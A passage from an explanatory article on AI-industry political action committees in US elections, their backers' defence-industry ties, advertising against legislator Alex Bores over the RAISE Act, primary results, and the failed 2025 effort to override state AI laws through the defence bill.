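| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz invests in Anduril; Lonsdale co-founded Palantir; Brockman's company supplies the Pentagon |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work; Carson was under secretary of the Army |
| Meta's groups | $65 million planned for 2026 | Meta is developing military headsets with Anduril |

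Both sides therefore have defence interests, so the dispute does not divide the military's supporters from its opponents. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the military to use AI under rules.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not regulate the armed forces. The group's leaders argued that laws like his would slow American companies and help China.

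One of the advertisements against Bores, from an affiliate of Leading the Future, attacked him for having worked at Palantir while the company sold software to the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left because of that work. The advertisement came close to the subject of government contracts, but it concerned immigration rather than war. The attack was odd coming from a group that Palantir's co-founder helped to fund, and it suggests that the strategists chose whatever would move Democratic voters in Manhattan.

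Public First Action's early advertising supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, among others. Ricketts had introduced a bill with Chris Coons to keep advanced chips from China, a national security measure that does not address autonomous weapons or targeting software.

The early primaries had mixed results. In North Carolina, an affiliate of Public First spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a challenge from her left in March. Two weeks later in Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. Cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also spent heavily in Illinois, so nobody can attribute either result to the AI money alone.

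None of these campaigns gave voters a choice about military AI. The best-known advertisements did not address whether a person should approve each strike or whether the Pentagon may buy Americans' location data. A donor with shares in Anduril may hope that a grateful legislator will later help with defence contracts, but showing that would require evidence of the legislator's votes or the donor's requests. The sums donated are evidence of how much the donors care about AI regulation in general.

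Frontier AI regulation and military AI policy overlap in Congress because the annual defence bill also includes measures unrelated to defence. In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to use that year's bill to override state AI laws, which was Leading the Future's main goal. They failed, partly because members of their own party objected. Had they succeeded, the most important AI provision in that year's defence law would have concerned companies' obligations to the states.
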